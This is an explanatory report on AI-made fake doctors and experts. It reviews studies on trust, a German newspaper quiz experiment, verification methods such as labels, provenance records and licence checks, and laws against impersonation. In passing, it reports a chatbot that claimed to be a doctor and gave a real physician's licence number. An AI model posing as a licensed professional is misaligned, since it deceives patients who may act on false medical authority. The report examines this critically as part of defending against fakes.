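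Trends in trust are also hard to interpret. Chan (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in Science*, reports that the share of American adults with great trust in science fell from 32% in June 2023 to 8% in June 2025. Fake doctors spread during the same period, but so did many other things that could affect trust. *Does medium matter?* (2026) notes that trust in scientists has declined among American conservatives, while belief in science remains high among nearly everyone. Supplement sellers have little reason to care about their customers' politics, so their fakes do not obviously explain a political divide.

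*Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, a small pilot study, found that people who had come across deepfakes before gave an AI doctor 5 to 10% higher ratings, not lower ones, for usability, trust and engagement. But the researchers did not choose who saw deepfakes, so those who had seen them may already have been more comfortable with technology. The avatar was also openly artificial, so trusting it is different from trusting a human doctor.

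Experiments on politics offer some indirect evidence. Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) found in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* that a deepfake lowered people's opinion of a Dutch politician but not, overall, of his party. In the American experiments on the liar's dividend, calling a genuine story misinformation did not lower trust in the media compared with saying nothing. Grohmann and colleagues also found no effect on trust in the media. A single fake, or a single false claim that something is fake, seems to affect opinions of the person or the recording much more than opinions of a whole group.

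The experiments suggest that one fake of Taylor-Robinson would do little to lower trust in professors. They are weaker evidence about people who see fake doctors every week, because they covered at most a few exposures. The effect may also differ between doctors and scientists. Most people have met a doctor and can judge the profession partly from experience, but they know epidemiologists almost entirely through recordings and news reports. If they come to doubt recordings, they lose more of their contact with epidemiologists than with doctors.

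Fakes could damage a profession's reputation in two ways, which need different experiments. Viewers who recognise a fake may become suspicious of the next doctor they see online. Those who don't recognise it may buy the capsule it advertises, find that it does nothing, and blame the professor it shows, and perhaps professors in general. The experiments on warnings resemble the first case. Nothing in the research on politicians resembles the second, because a fake political speech doesn't offer voters a product to test.

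In a direct test, researchers would show one group several fake doctors over a few weeks and another group genuine doctors, and tell only some of the first group about the fakes. They would then ask participants how much they trust the impersonated doctors, online videos, their own doctor and doctors generally. The test would need about 1,600 people per group to reliably detect a fall in trust of a tenth of a standard deviation. The German experiment, with 182 people in total, could reliably detect only effects four times as big.

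The researchers would need to test whether participants still believed genuine doctors and acted on their advice, as well as asking about trust. Hoes and colleagues found that, after warnings about misinformation, people can stop believing true claims while their trust stays the same. Conversely, people may say they trust the news less but turn to a familiar newspaper more, which an experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* tested.

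## Whether people turn to sources they already trust

A patient who stops believing the doctors she sees on her phone might give up on experts altogether, or go back to a doctor she has known for years. A survey could record lower trust in both cases, so researchers have to observe what people do to tell the two apart. The best evidence comes from a newspaper's readers rather than from patients.

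### A quiz for newspaper readers

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. One of the four researchers works there. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people took a short quiz after the newspaper invited them by email or through a pop-up on its website. All but 1,004 were subscribers, and about half were 60 or older.

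About half the participants, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had made. The others saw pairs of genuine pictures and had to say which countries they came from. Participants got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz and 88.4% on the country quiz. Each AI question had four possible answers (left, right, both or neither), so random guessing would have scored 25% on average. More than a third of the people who took the AI quiz got all three questions wrong.

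Afterwards, these people were more concerned about disinformation than those who had taken the other quiz, by 0.31 standard deviations. That is only about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6, because nearly everyone was already close to the top.

People who took the AI quiz also trusted every news source slightly less, including the SZ. On a scale from 0 to 3, their trust in the SZ was about 0.02 points below the average of 2.91 among people who took the quiz about countries, as if one reader in 50 had lowered their score by a point. For a typical source, trust fell by about 0.05 standard deviations. An earlier version of the paper by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) reported a fall of 0.1 standard deviations, which is close to the fall in an index that combines all six sources in the survey.

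These answers alone suggest that the quiz did the newspaper a little harm. But the researchers also had data on how about 6,000 of the participants used the SZ's website. In the three days after the quiz, people who had taken the AI version visited 2.5% more often than the others, or roughly one extra visit for every three readers. The difference then shrank, and after the first five days it was no longer statistically significant.

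Subscribers who had taken the AI quiz were also less likely to cancel. After five months, the share still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher than in the other group. Few people in either group cancelled, so this small difference amounts to about a third fewer cancellations. The researchers estimate that this reduction would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

A difference this large would occur only about 1% of the time if the quiz had no effect. Still, with about 3,000 subscribers in each group, the difference amounts to around 35 people's decisions. It is also odd that the effect on cancellations grew from month to month while the effect on visits was disappearing. Perhaps a few extra visits helped some readers keep a habit they would otherwise have lost, but the experiment did not test this.

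The researchers registered their plan in advance. In *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, Campante (2025) lists visits and subscriptions among the main outcomes but does not specify the period over which the team would measure them. The choice of a three-day period matters little, because a weaker increase in visits also appears over ten days and two weeks.

Another possible explanation is that people enjoyed the AI quiz and came back for similar content. However, the researchers found similar results when they excluded visits to the newspaper's surveys, and participants did not read more articles about AI. Readers may also have given the SZ credit for warning them, which is harder to rule out. If they had learned the same lesson from a TikTok video, they might not have gone to the SZ afterwards.

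The change in attitudes may not have lasted. The researchers present a February 2026 survey of 1,683 people as evidence on longer-run effects, and it found no significant difference in concern or in trust in any source. But the survey used a different sample, in which almost everyone gave the SZ the highest possible trust score, so it can't clearly show whether the original effects had faded.

The same team has run a much larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). In September and October 2025, it divided about 150,000 SZ subscribers into three groups. One group got access to an article on how to spot deepfake videos, with a quiz. Another got an email with a link to a different story, and the third got no email. This trial is closer to the problem of fake experts because it uses videos, and it gives readers advice as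 well as a warning. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

### How fakes can make a good source more valuable

Campante had suspected that trustworthiness would become very valuable if it became scarce, according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. The team's model shows how this could happen even while people trust a news source less.

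In the model, readers want to know the truth, and each news source gives them a noisy version of it. The noise in a source is its variance, which measures how widely its reports scatter around the truth. The noisier a source is, the less people use it. Generative AI adds an amount of noise, Δ, to an ordinary source. A trustworthy source can catch some of the fakes, so its noise rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. If the trustworthy source starts with noise σ₁ and the ordinary one with σ₂, then:

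Trustworthy source: σ₁ becomes σ₁ + αΔ

Ordinary source: σ₂ becomes σ₂ + Δ

The trustworthy source is less accurate than it was, so readers have reason to trust it a little less. But the difference in noise between the two sources has grown by (1 − α)Δ, so readers have more to gain from choosing the better one.

Whether they rely on it more depends on how large α is. Suppose a reader averages the two sources, weighting each in inverse proportion to its noise, as is standard for measurements of unequal quality. In this invented example, σ₁ is 2, σ₂ is 4 and Δ is 4.

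| | Before AI fakes | After, if α = 0.25 | After, if α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the trustworthy source | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Noise in the ordinary source | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Difference | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Weight on the trustworthy source | 67% | 73% | 62% |

If α is 0.25, the reader relies more on the trustworthy source than before. If α is 0.75, she relies on it less, because its noise has risen by a larger proportion than the ordinary source's, even though the difference in noise between them has grown. With this rule, she relies on it more only if α is below σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.5 here. Campante and colleagues similarly expect demand to grow only for sources that are trustworthy enough.

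She might also give up on both. Even when α is 0.25, the trustworthy source is noisier than before, and a reader who won't tolerate noise above 2.5 would stop using it.

The experiment's results fit the model fairly well but test only part of it. Trust fell by about 0.05 points for Instagram and the tabloid *Bild*, more than twice as much as for the SZ, as the model would predict. It fell by only 0.02 points for TikTok, perhaps because its average score was already just 0.26 out of 3. The researchers could see only what people did on the SZ's own site, so they cannot tell whether readers switched from worse sources or simply read more news.

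### From newspapers to experts

No comparable experiment seems to have been run with a hospital or a doctor. The result could carry over only to people who have an expert they trust, because nearly everyone in the German experiment already trusted the SZ, and most were paying for it.

The increase in visits came from heavy readers, who visited about 11 times a day. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, became just as concerned about disinformation, but their visits did not detectably increase. They may still have responded in the same proportion as heavy readers, because a 2.5% increase for a light reader would be less than 0.01 visits a day, which the experiment was far too small to detect. The result therefore doesn't show that fakes send people back only to sources they use all the time.

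The expert must also be hard to fake. α is close to 0 for a family doctor whom a patient sees in person, because a deepfake cannot take the doctor's place there. For a doctor she knows only from television, α could be above 1, a case the model leaves out. Fakers prefer to copy people whom viewers trust, so they may add more noise to videos of Sanjay Gupta than to videos of an unknown doctor. A viewer who responds to fakes by looking for a familiar expert online could easily end up watching a fake of that expert.

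The trusted source must also be easy to reach. An SZ subscriber only has to open a website she already pays for, whereas a patient may have to wait weeks for an appointment or pay for it. A 2.5% increase in website visits that cost subscribers nothing extra is weak evidence of how many people would wait or pay for an appointment.

Finally, people can visit a source without believing it, and the researchers did not ask whether participants believed what they read in the SZ. Someone who visits more often because she is worried may also doubt more of what she finds there. Similarly, a patient could ask her doctor more questions but follow less of the advice.

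### Trust in scientists and doctors

Most people seem to have some trust in experts. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports an average trust in scientists of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 among nearly 72,000 people surveyed in 2022 and 2023. Most of the fake doctors described earlier appeared after that, so the survey is more useful as a baseline than as evidence about their effect.

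More recent surveys in the United States repeat the same questions. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the latest figures from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether people have confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Gallup asks people to rate the honesty and ethics of various professions, and published its latest results in *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asks whether people are confident that their own doctor or nurse and the federal health agencies give trustworthy information about public health.

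| Survey | Measure | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and Kikuchi | At least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | 87% | 73% | 76% | 77% (October 2025) |
| Gallup | Doctors' ethics rated high or very high | 77% | – | 53% | 57% (December 2025) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Confident in own healthcare provider | – | 87–90% | 88% | 87% (August 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Confident in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | – | – | 72% | 61% (August 2026) |

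Trust in scientists and doctors is lower than in 2020, but it has not fallen further while fake doctors have spread. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in scientists rose from 23% in October 2023 to 28% in October 2025, whereas Chan reported a steep fall over roughly the same period. The surveys asked different questions, but the contrast is a good reason not to base an argument about deepfakes on a single trend.

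### Why the trends cannot isolate the effect of fakes

The pandemic explains much of the pattern. Most of the fall in confidence in scientists had happened by December 2021, before AI-made fake experts were common. Doctors' ratings were also unusually high in 2020, up from 65% in 2019 according to an earlier Gallup report, so part of their later fall was a return to normal.

Politics also affects whom people trust. Between April 2020 and December 2021, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell by 22 percentage points, while Democrats' views hardly changed. By October 2025, 65% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats had that much confidence. Confidence in the CDC and two other federal health agencies fell during 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary. Fake experts are a poor explanation for that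 fall, because people's confidence in their own doctors and nurses stayed the same.

People have also lost trust in professions that nobody has much reason to fake. Gallup has asked people to rate the ethics of 11 professions every year since 1999, and the average share giving a high rating is now 29%, the lowest on record. High school teachers, clergy and business executives all reached new lows in December 2025. Doctors, whom fakers constantly impersonate, gained four points that year. *The surprising truth about trust in science* describes a sharp fall in strong confidence in science in 2022 as part of a wider loss of trust in American civic institutions.

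The cost of health care and access to it can also change people's answers. Polling by KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that white adults and college graduates are more likely to trust their doctors, which may reflect better access to health care. If more people lost their health insurance, and with it their regular doctor, trust in doctors could fall even without deepfakes.

None of this shows that fakes have had no effect. Pew's measure of trust in scientists rose four points between 2023 and 2025. Trust may have recovered by four points after the pandemic with no effect from fakes, or it might have recovered by six if fakes had not reduced it by two. A two-point effect would also be hard to detect in a survey like Annenberg's, which has a margin of error of about three points.

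In December 2025 a reporter asked Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), about falling trust in his agency. He pointed to a study in which trust in doctors and hospitals had fallen, suggesting the agency was part of a general decline. Annenberg replied that the fall in that study came mostly during the pandemic, and that trust in people's own providers had been fairly flat since 2023. Blaming deepfakes for the same fall would misread the trend in a similar way.

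Researchers could learn more by comparing places that fakes reached at different times. Suppose advertisements with a fake doctor ran in one Belgian region months before they reached another, and trust in that doctor fell earlier in the first region. The pandemic and national politics would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### Where people say they check

A trusted source can help people only if they think of using it when they see something doubtful. In 2025, the Reuters Institute, a research centre for journalism at the University of Oxford, asked people in many countries how they would check a news story they suspected was false. According to *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, 38% named news sources they trust. This was the most common answer, followed closely by official sources and search engines, but most people did not give it. The share who would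 rely on news publishers rises to 43% if it includes people who would look for them through a search engine or on social media.

In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where trust in news is relatively high, about half the respondents said they would turn to news sources. The share is lower in France, Italy and Spain, where people trust the news less. This fits the idea that fakes lead people back to good sources only where people already trust some of them. But the countries differ in many other ways, and people may overstate how often they check anything. The survey was also about news, whereas someone with doubts about a medicine might go to a pharmacist.

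Younger adults named trusted news about as often as older adults, but were much more likely to also name social media, other users' comments and AI chatbots. Comments are a risky way to check whether a doctor is real, since the seller can fill them with praise or get viewers to fill them, as the invented "Dr Alejandro Gómez" did.

People do not always get their news from sources they trust. In the institute's 2026 survey, 62% of people were concerned about false or misleading information, up four points from the year before. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that only 22% trusted news on social media and 20% trusted news from AI chatbots. Yet people are getting more of their news from both. They may use social media anyway because it is convenient or because their friends are there.

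This trend is the opposite of what the German experiment found. A quiz that increases visits to a good newspaper by 2.5% for a few days will not offset a general move towards social media. The experiment isolates the effect of worry about fakes on readers, but many other things are changing at the same time.

In its summary of the survey, the University of Oxford (2026) reports that people still largely trust the news providers they know best, but that some disengage and others rely on whatever appears in their feeds. Both groups may be hard to reach with advice to go back to a trusted source.

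### People with no source they trust

In a survey of 2,480 American adults in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 16% had no doctor or other health care provider they trusted to answer their questions. Of these people, 46% thought it was probably or definitely true that Covid vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of those who had a trusted provider. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, education, party and insurance.

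A trusted doctor may talk patients out of such beliefs. But the belief may also come first, because people who think vaccines have killed millions have a reason to distrust the doctors who recommend them. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and it did not cover deepfakes. The 24% figure also suggests having a trusted doctor is far from complete protection. A doctor can help only if the patient asks in time, and some of the patients in Taiwan saw the real Da-Wen Lu only after buying the products.

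Among people without a trusted provider, 36% are uninsured, compared with 7% of other people, so checking a claim with a doctor would often cost them more. Some look for advice online instead. KFF reports that about one in six people who use social media for health information, and about one in five who ask AI chatbots about their health, say difficulty getting or affording care is a major reason. Fake doctors are most common on social media. On a channel like the South Korean one described earlier, even a video that looks genuine to a viewer may have only a one in three chance of being genuine.

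The Reuters Institute found a similar pattern with news. People with little formal education were less likely to say they would check news media, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers, and more likely to say they did not know where to check. Overall, 13% of respondents did not know. The figure was 29% among people who could not say where they stood politically, a fifth of the sample.

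In the model, these people have no source with a low α. When fakes spread, every source they use gets noisier by the full Δ, so they can either rely on worse information or use less of it. A warning about deepfakes could protect them from a dangerous product, but experiments on warnings suggest it could also make them doubt a genuine doctor whose video was the only good advice they were likely to see.

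Cheaper ways to ask a real person would help some people. A pharmacist can often answer a question about a supplement without an appointment, and 53% of Americans rate pharmacists' ethics highly, nearly as many as for doctors. A free telephone line staffed by nurses could answer such questions for people with no pharmacy nearby.

Cost is only part of the problem. Nearly two-thirds of the Americans without a trusted provider have health insurance. Some may not have found a regular doctor, but KFF points out that others may distrust doctors in general. People who distrust doctors might still prefer the advice of "Dr. Valentine" even if they could easily get an appointment.

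## Ways to prove that an expert is real

Patients who have no doctor to ask need another way to find out whether the doctor in a video is real. Labels, signed records, licence checks, face matching and official websites can all help, but they prove different things.

Suppose a kidney specialist says in a two-minute video for her hospital's website, "If you have severe kidney disease, you should stop taking metformin. Everyone else should carry on." A supplement seller cuts the video down to "you should stop taking metformin", films it off a screen and posts it on TikTok. The doctor is real, she said those words, and nobody used AI, but the clip could persuade people with diabetes to give up a treatment they need.

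### Labels on AI content

A viewer who sees the label "AI-generated" learns that software made at least part of a video, but not whether the advice is right or the doctor exists. The invented Dr. Valentine would get the same label as a hospital's AI presenter reading an accurate script.

Labels seem to make people believe content less without necessarily helping them judge it better. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw a text labelled as AI-generated and half the same text without the label. People who saw the label rated the text as less accurate. Earlier experiments had mixed results, and some found no significant effect on credibility.

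The wording of a label also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research that compared labels saying how a post was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better suited to discouraging sharing. "This professor did not say this" would therefore probably have done more against the menopause video than "AI-generated". However, somebody has to investigate before adding the stronger label, whereas software can add an AI label automatically.

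The metformin clip would rightly get no AI label, because it makes its misleading claim with real footage. Another experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* suggests that the lack of a label could make the clip more persuasive. Labels on AI-made pictures lowered belief in the false claims that the pictures illustrated. But participants also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled pictures, and more willing to believe false claims with pictures made by people, which is the group the seller's clip belongs to.

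### When only some fakes have labels

Many fakes have no label, including those on most of the Spanish-language channels that impersonated John Mearsheimer. Viewers therefore have to decide what to conclude when a label is missing.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 expert videos are fake, that the platform never labels a genuine one as fake, and that the viewer cannot spot fakes herself.

| | No labels | Platform labels 60% of fakes, and she knows it | Platform labels 10% of fakes, but she thinks it labels 95% |
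|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes without a label | 500 | 200 | 450 |
| Chance that an unlabelled video is genuine | 50% | 71% | 53% |
| Her confidence that it is genuine | 50% | 71% | 95% |

A viewer who knows that the platform labels 60% of fakes is right to believe unlabelled videos more than before. If there are 500 fakes, the 200 without labels also become more credible to her, but she can now reject the other 300, so the labels help her overall. If she greatly overestimates how many fakes the platform catches, she becomes almost certain that unlabelled videos are genuine when they are barely more likely to be genuine than fake.

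When only some items carry a warning, people seem to find the others more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. That research used warnings on disputed content, so AI labels may have a larger or smaller effect.

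The same paper describes a related experiment with Airbnb profiles written entirely by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds also mix the two, so a label on an AI doctor may have more effect there than on a site where every presenter is artificial.

A platform could reduce the problem by regularly publishing estimates of the share of fakes it misses. People would have to carefully check a random sample of videos to produce these estimates, because the platform's own detection system cannot count the fakes it overlooks.

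### Provenance records

Another approach is to attach a provenance record to genuine recordings. This is signed data about where a file came from and how it was edited. The best-known system is Content Credentials, which uses an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a file can carry a signed record of its history. A camera or editing program produces statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. It links these statements cryptographically to the file and signs them with a digital certificate that identifies the signer, and software can then check the signature. Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, and Adobe's programs and some image generators also attach these records.

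A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the statements since they were signed. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature cannot show that the statements are complete or that the scene is true. Someone could film an actor in a white coat, or a screen playing a deepfake, and the record would correctly state that a camera made the recording.

The hospital could sign the kidney specialist's original video, but the seller's clip would have no record because filming a screen creates a new file. Screenshots and most website uploads also remove records. A missing record is not evidence of a fake. Viewers who treated it as evidence would also reject an honest excerpt that a patient had recorded for her sister.

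A watermark, which is a signal hidden in the picture or sound, might help. It holds less information than a record but is more likely to survive copying. If the hospital had added one and TikTok looked for it, TikTok could link the clip to the original record and video, where viewers could hear the whole sentence.

The standard also has security problems. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that it does not achieve its stated security goals. They call the idea promising but advise against relying on it yet for uses such as journalism or legal evidence. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that signing certificates will vary in security, and that no guidance exists on how to show this to viewers. A record from a badly secured app could look as trustworthy as one from a hospital.

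*Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study of how sighted and blind people use provenance information, cites a 2023 experiment by Feng and colleagues in which this information often made participants doubt deceptive media. When the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest media. The experiment gives better evidence of improved discernment than most experiments on AI labels do, but only for files whose records have survived.

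### Licence checks

A platform could ask anyone who claims to be a doctor for a licence number and look it up on the medical register. This would stop many invented doctors, including Valentine, unless the faker stole a real doctor's number. Think Global Health, an online magazine, cites a case in which a chatbot claimed to be a doctor and gave the licence number of a real doctor in California.

The platform therefore also has to check that the licence holder controls the account. It could, for example, send a code to the address on the register. Better still, doctors could list their official accounts on the register, so viewers could check an account without relying on the platform.

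The kidney specialist would pass any licence check but the seller would not, so a badge that appeared only on verified doctors' accounts would be missing from the seller's clip. Viewers might not notice, because they would see a real doctor talking, and many honest people repost doctors' videos.

Most scientists and economists have no professional licence that could be checked. A university could confirm that Mearsheimer works there, but no register lists everyone qualified to discuss foreign policy. No experiment seems to have tested whether licence badges help people tell real experts from fake ones. Existing badges are not encouraging, since three of the AI-doctor accounts that Maldita.es found on Instagram had a badge from Meta.

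### Alerting the person in the video

Likeness matching searches a platform for copies of a person's face or voice. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) explains that YouTube scans new uploads for AI-altered videos of people who have enrolled. Enrolled people can review the matches and ask YouTube to remove them, and YouTube can now also block matches. YouTube added voice matching in September 2026 to make the results more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). TikTok was testing a similar tool in July (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*).

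Matching can protect viewers by reducing the number of fakes they see, but it doesn't prove anything to them, because they never learn that the system blocked a fake. In the earlier example based on South Korean figures, a video that the viewer accepted had a one in three chance of being genuine. If matching removed half of the fakes, that chance would rise to one in two, even if she got no better at spotting them. The real improvement could be much smaller, because matching misses invented doctors and fakes of real experts who have not enrolled.

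Matching saves experts from searching for fakes, but they may still have to review the results. It also might not help the kidney specialist, because the clip of her is real footage and the tool is meant for removing AI fakes. The system could recognise her face, but she would have to complain that the clip was misleading or infringed the hospital's copyright.

### Official channels

The simplest way to check the metformin clip is to find the original video on the hospital's website. If the site is real and hasn't been hacked, finding the video there shows that the hospital published it. The viewer can also hear what the doctor said before and after the words in the clip.

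A clip missing from an official site may still be genuine, because experts also appear elsewhere. Hospitals and universities could solve much of this problem by listing their experts' outside appearances, with links to the original recordings. They could also post corrections. Think Global Health recommends checking official directories of clinicians and quickly countering fakes through channels the community trusts. It also suggests that a single complaint should reach platforms, medical councils and regulators at once.

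No experiment appears to have tested whether sending people to official channels improves discernment, and the same seems to be true of licence badges. The newspaper experiment in Germany showed only that worried readers visited a trusted website slightly more often. People also have to be suspicious enough to check an official channel, whereas a label or link beside the clip would reach them without any effort on their part.

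### What the rules require

Lawmakers and professional bodies have proposed or passed several rules on fake experts. Some protect the person whose face or voice a faker copies, while others protect the audience.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Mainly protects | Reaches invented experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association (AMA) framework | Guidelines, not law | Both | Yes, through rules on labels and titles |
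| California's AB 489 | In force | Audience | Yes, if an AI system implies that it has a licence |
| EU transparency duties | In force | Audience | Yes for hidden marks, less clearly for visible labels |
| Danish bill on likeness | Introduced, not in force | Experts | No |
| China's credential requirement | Reported, enforcement unclear | Audience | Yes, if platforms check |

The AMA's framework, AMA's *AI-Generated Deepfakes*, dates from March 2026 and has seven parts:

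1. A doctor's name, image, voice and digital replicas are protected.
2. Nobody may use a doctor's identity in a deceptive fake that is likely to mislead patients about their health.
3. Any use of a doctor's identity in AI content needs specific consent, which the doctor can withdraw.
4. AI content that depicts a doctor needs a clear label and a watermark, and patients must know before they interact with an AI-generated health professional.
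5. Platforms, hospitals and AI companies share responsibility for preventing impersonation.
6. Doctors can get fakes removed, and a federal agency can investigate and seek penalties.
7. Doctors do not have to do the monitoring themselves.

The second part would seem to cover the metformin clip, because it applies to "materially altered" content as well as AI-generated content. The fifth would cover invented doctors by banning the use of health professionals' titles in AI-generated content. Read literally, it would also stop a real doctor from using her title in an AI video she had approved. That is hard to reconcile with the rule on consent and with the AMA's view, described in Henry's *Deepfake “doctors” are a problem*, that deepfake technology can help educate patients.

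The AMA's framework is not yet legally binding. Narang (2026), in *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk*, reports that the AMA wants lawmakers to turn it into legal obligations. The AMA also supports the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law against unauthorised digital replicas.

California already has a narrower law, AB 489, which forbids AI systems from implying that they have a health care licence. Narang lists it, along with laws in Oregon and Nebraska, among state measures against AI chatbots that practise medicine or impersonate human professionals. AB 489 covers implied licences, so it can apply even if no real doctor's identity has been stolen. It is less clear whether it covers somebody who uses a general video generator to make a fake doctor. Another California law, AB 853, deals with missing provenance records. As signed in 2025, it requires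 large platforms to show users these records from January 2027 and forbids them from knowingly removing the records where this is technically feasible.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required companies that make or use AI to label content that falsely looks authentic (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Makers of older AI systems had until 2 December to add a mark that software can read. The maximum fine for failing to add it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

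The duty to add a hidden mark should cover invented doctors as well as copies of real ones. It falls on the company that makes the AI tool, so it does not depend on the faker's honesty. The duty to tell viewers about deepfakes is less certain to cover invented doctors, because the law defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events. A faker could argue that Valentine does not resemble any existing person. Neither duty covers fake experts made with stock photographs, like some of those in the Kilo advertisements.

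Denmark's bill would make it illegal to share a realistic digital imitation of someone's appearance or voice without their consent. Nine parties agreed on the idea in 2025, according to the culture ministry (Kulturministeriet). *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, gives 1 July 2026 as the expected start date, but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on 8 October. She hopes it will take effect around the new year.

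The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the bill would work through the EU's Digital Services Act, under which people can notify platforms of illegal content. An expert like Søren Brostrøm would then have a clear legal reason to demand the removal of a fake advertisement. Removing it would also protect patients, but only after somebody had noticed the fake. The bill would not help with Valentine, who imitates nobody, or with the metformin clip, which is a real recording.

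China requires AI providers to identify synthetic content. In October 2025, news outlets reported that influencers there also now had to prove their qualifications before discussing medicine, law, finance or education. This requirement may not be entirely new, since a 2022 code of conduct already required such qualifications of livestreamers. It is unclear how consistently platforms enforce it. Consistent enforcement would exclude invented experts, but also patients who want to describe their own illness and critics without the right degree.

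### Objections to verification

China's requirement illustrates a more general worry that verification favours people and institutions that already have authority. A big hospital can afford staff to sign its videos and watch for fakes, while a village doctor may not have time. Verification may also be most useful to people who are already careful. *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) surveyed 54 specialists, a third of whom said that public-awareness tools mainly reach people who are confident with technology.

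Cheap identity checks would reduce this problem. A village doctor has the same kind of licence as a famous surgeon, so a badge based on the medical register would treat them equally. Platforms could also let unverified people speak without labelling them as doctors. A good researcher in a country without an online register would still have no badge, and viewers might wrongly take that as a bad sign.

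Verified experts can also be wrong or dishonest. A licensed doctor may take money to praise a useless supplement, and a badge could make her more persuasive. This is a good reason for a badge to read "licensed doctor" rather than "trusted source". Verification still helps, because patients can report a real doctor to the body that licensed her. A doctor who could lose her licence has more reason to be careful than the anonymous owner of an avatar.

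Rules on removal carry a different risk, because platforms may take down satire and criticism along with fakes. The Danish bill exempts both, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Justitia, a Danish legal think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", and a member of the parliament's culture committee (Kulturudvalget) raised this concern with the minister. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants courts to decide, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). She has seen her own profile picture turned into a video of her speaking, and thinks such a video can mislead people even if it ends with the word "satire".

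Courts are slow, though, and a platform that fears a fine may remove a parody long before a judge sees it. Experts could also misuse the rules to have genuine recordings of themselves blocked as deepfakes. An appeal process gives some protection against this. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that uploaders can dispute such claims on four grounds, and that a blocked video does not count as a strike against their channel.

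A narrower rule would also ban less satire. The AMA would ban a fake only if it falsely conveys a doctor's endorsement, authorship or medical judgement and is likely to mislead a reasonable patient about a health decision. That would cover the fake Brostrøm advertisement, but not an obviously satirical sketch in which he prescribes pastries.

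## Deciding whether to believe an AI adviser

Someone who doubts a doctor's video can ask a chatbot about it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week. ChatGPT is an AI adviser, meaning an AI system that people consult for expert judgement and that does not pose as a human. Its users don't have to wonder whether a real doctor wrote the answer, but they usually can't check what it tells them about metformin any better than they could check what the doctor in the video said.

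### How far people believe AI advice

People seem to be bad at noticing when AI gives poor medical advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024) collected 150 questions from HealthTap, where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians then judged the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

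About 100 people tried to tell which answers came from doctors and which from AI. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Another group rated answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the accurate AI answers highest and the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They also said they would probably follow the inaccurate advice.

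One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help, but "this is not guaranteed". A layperson could easily mistake this cautious wording for expertise.

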